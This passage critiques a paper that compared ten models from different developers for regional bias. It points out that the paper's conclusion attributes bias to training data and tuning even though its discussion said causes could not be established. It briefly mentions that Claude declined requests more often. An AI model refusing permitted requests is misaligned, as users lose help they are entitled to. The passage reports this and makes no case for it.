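The paper concludes that training data and tuning strongly shape regional bias, although its discussion said the study could not establish causes. The study compared ten finished models from different developers. These models differ in size, age and training all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of those factors made Claude decline more often.
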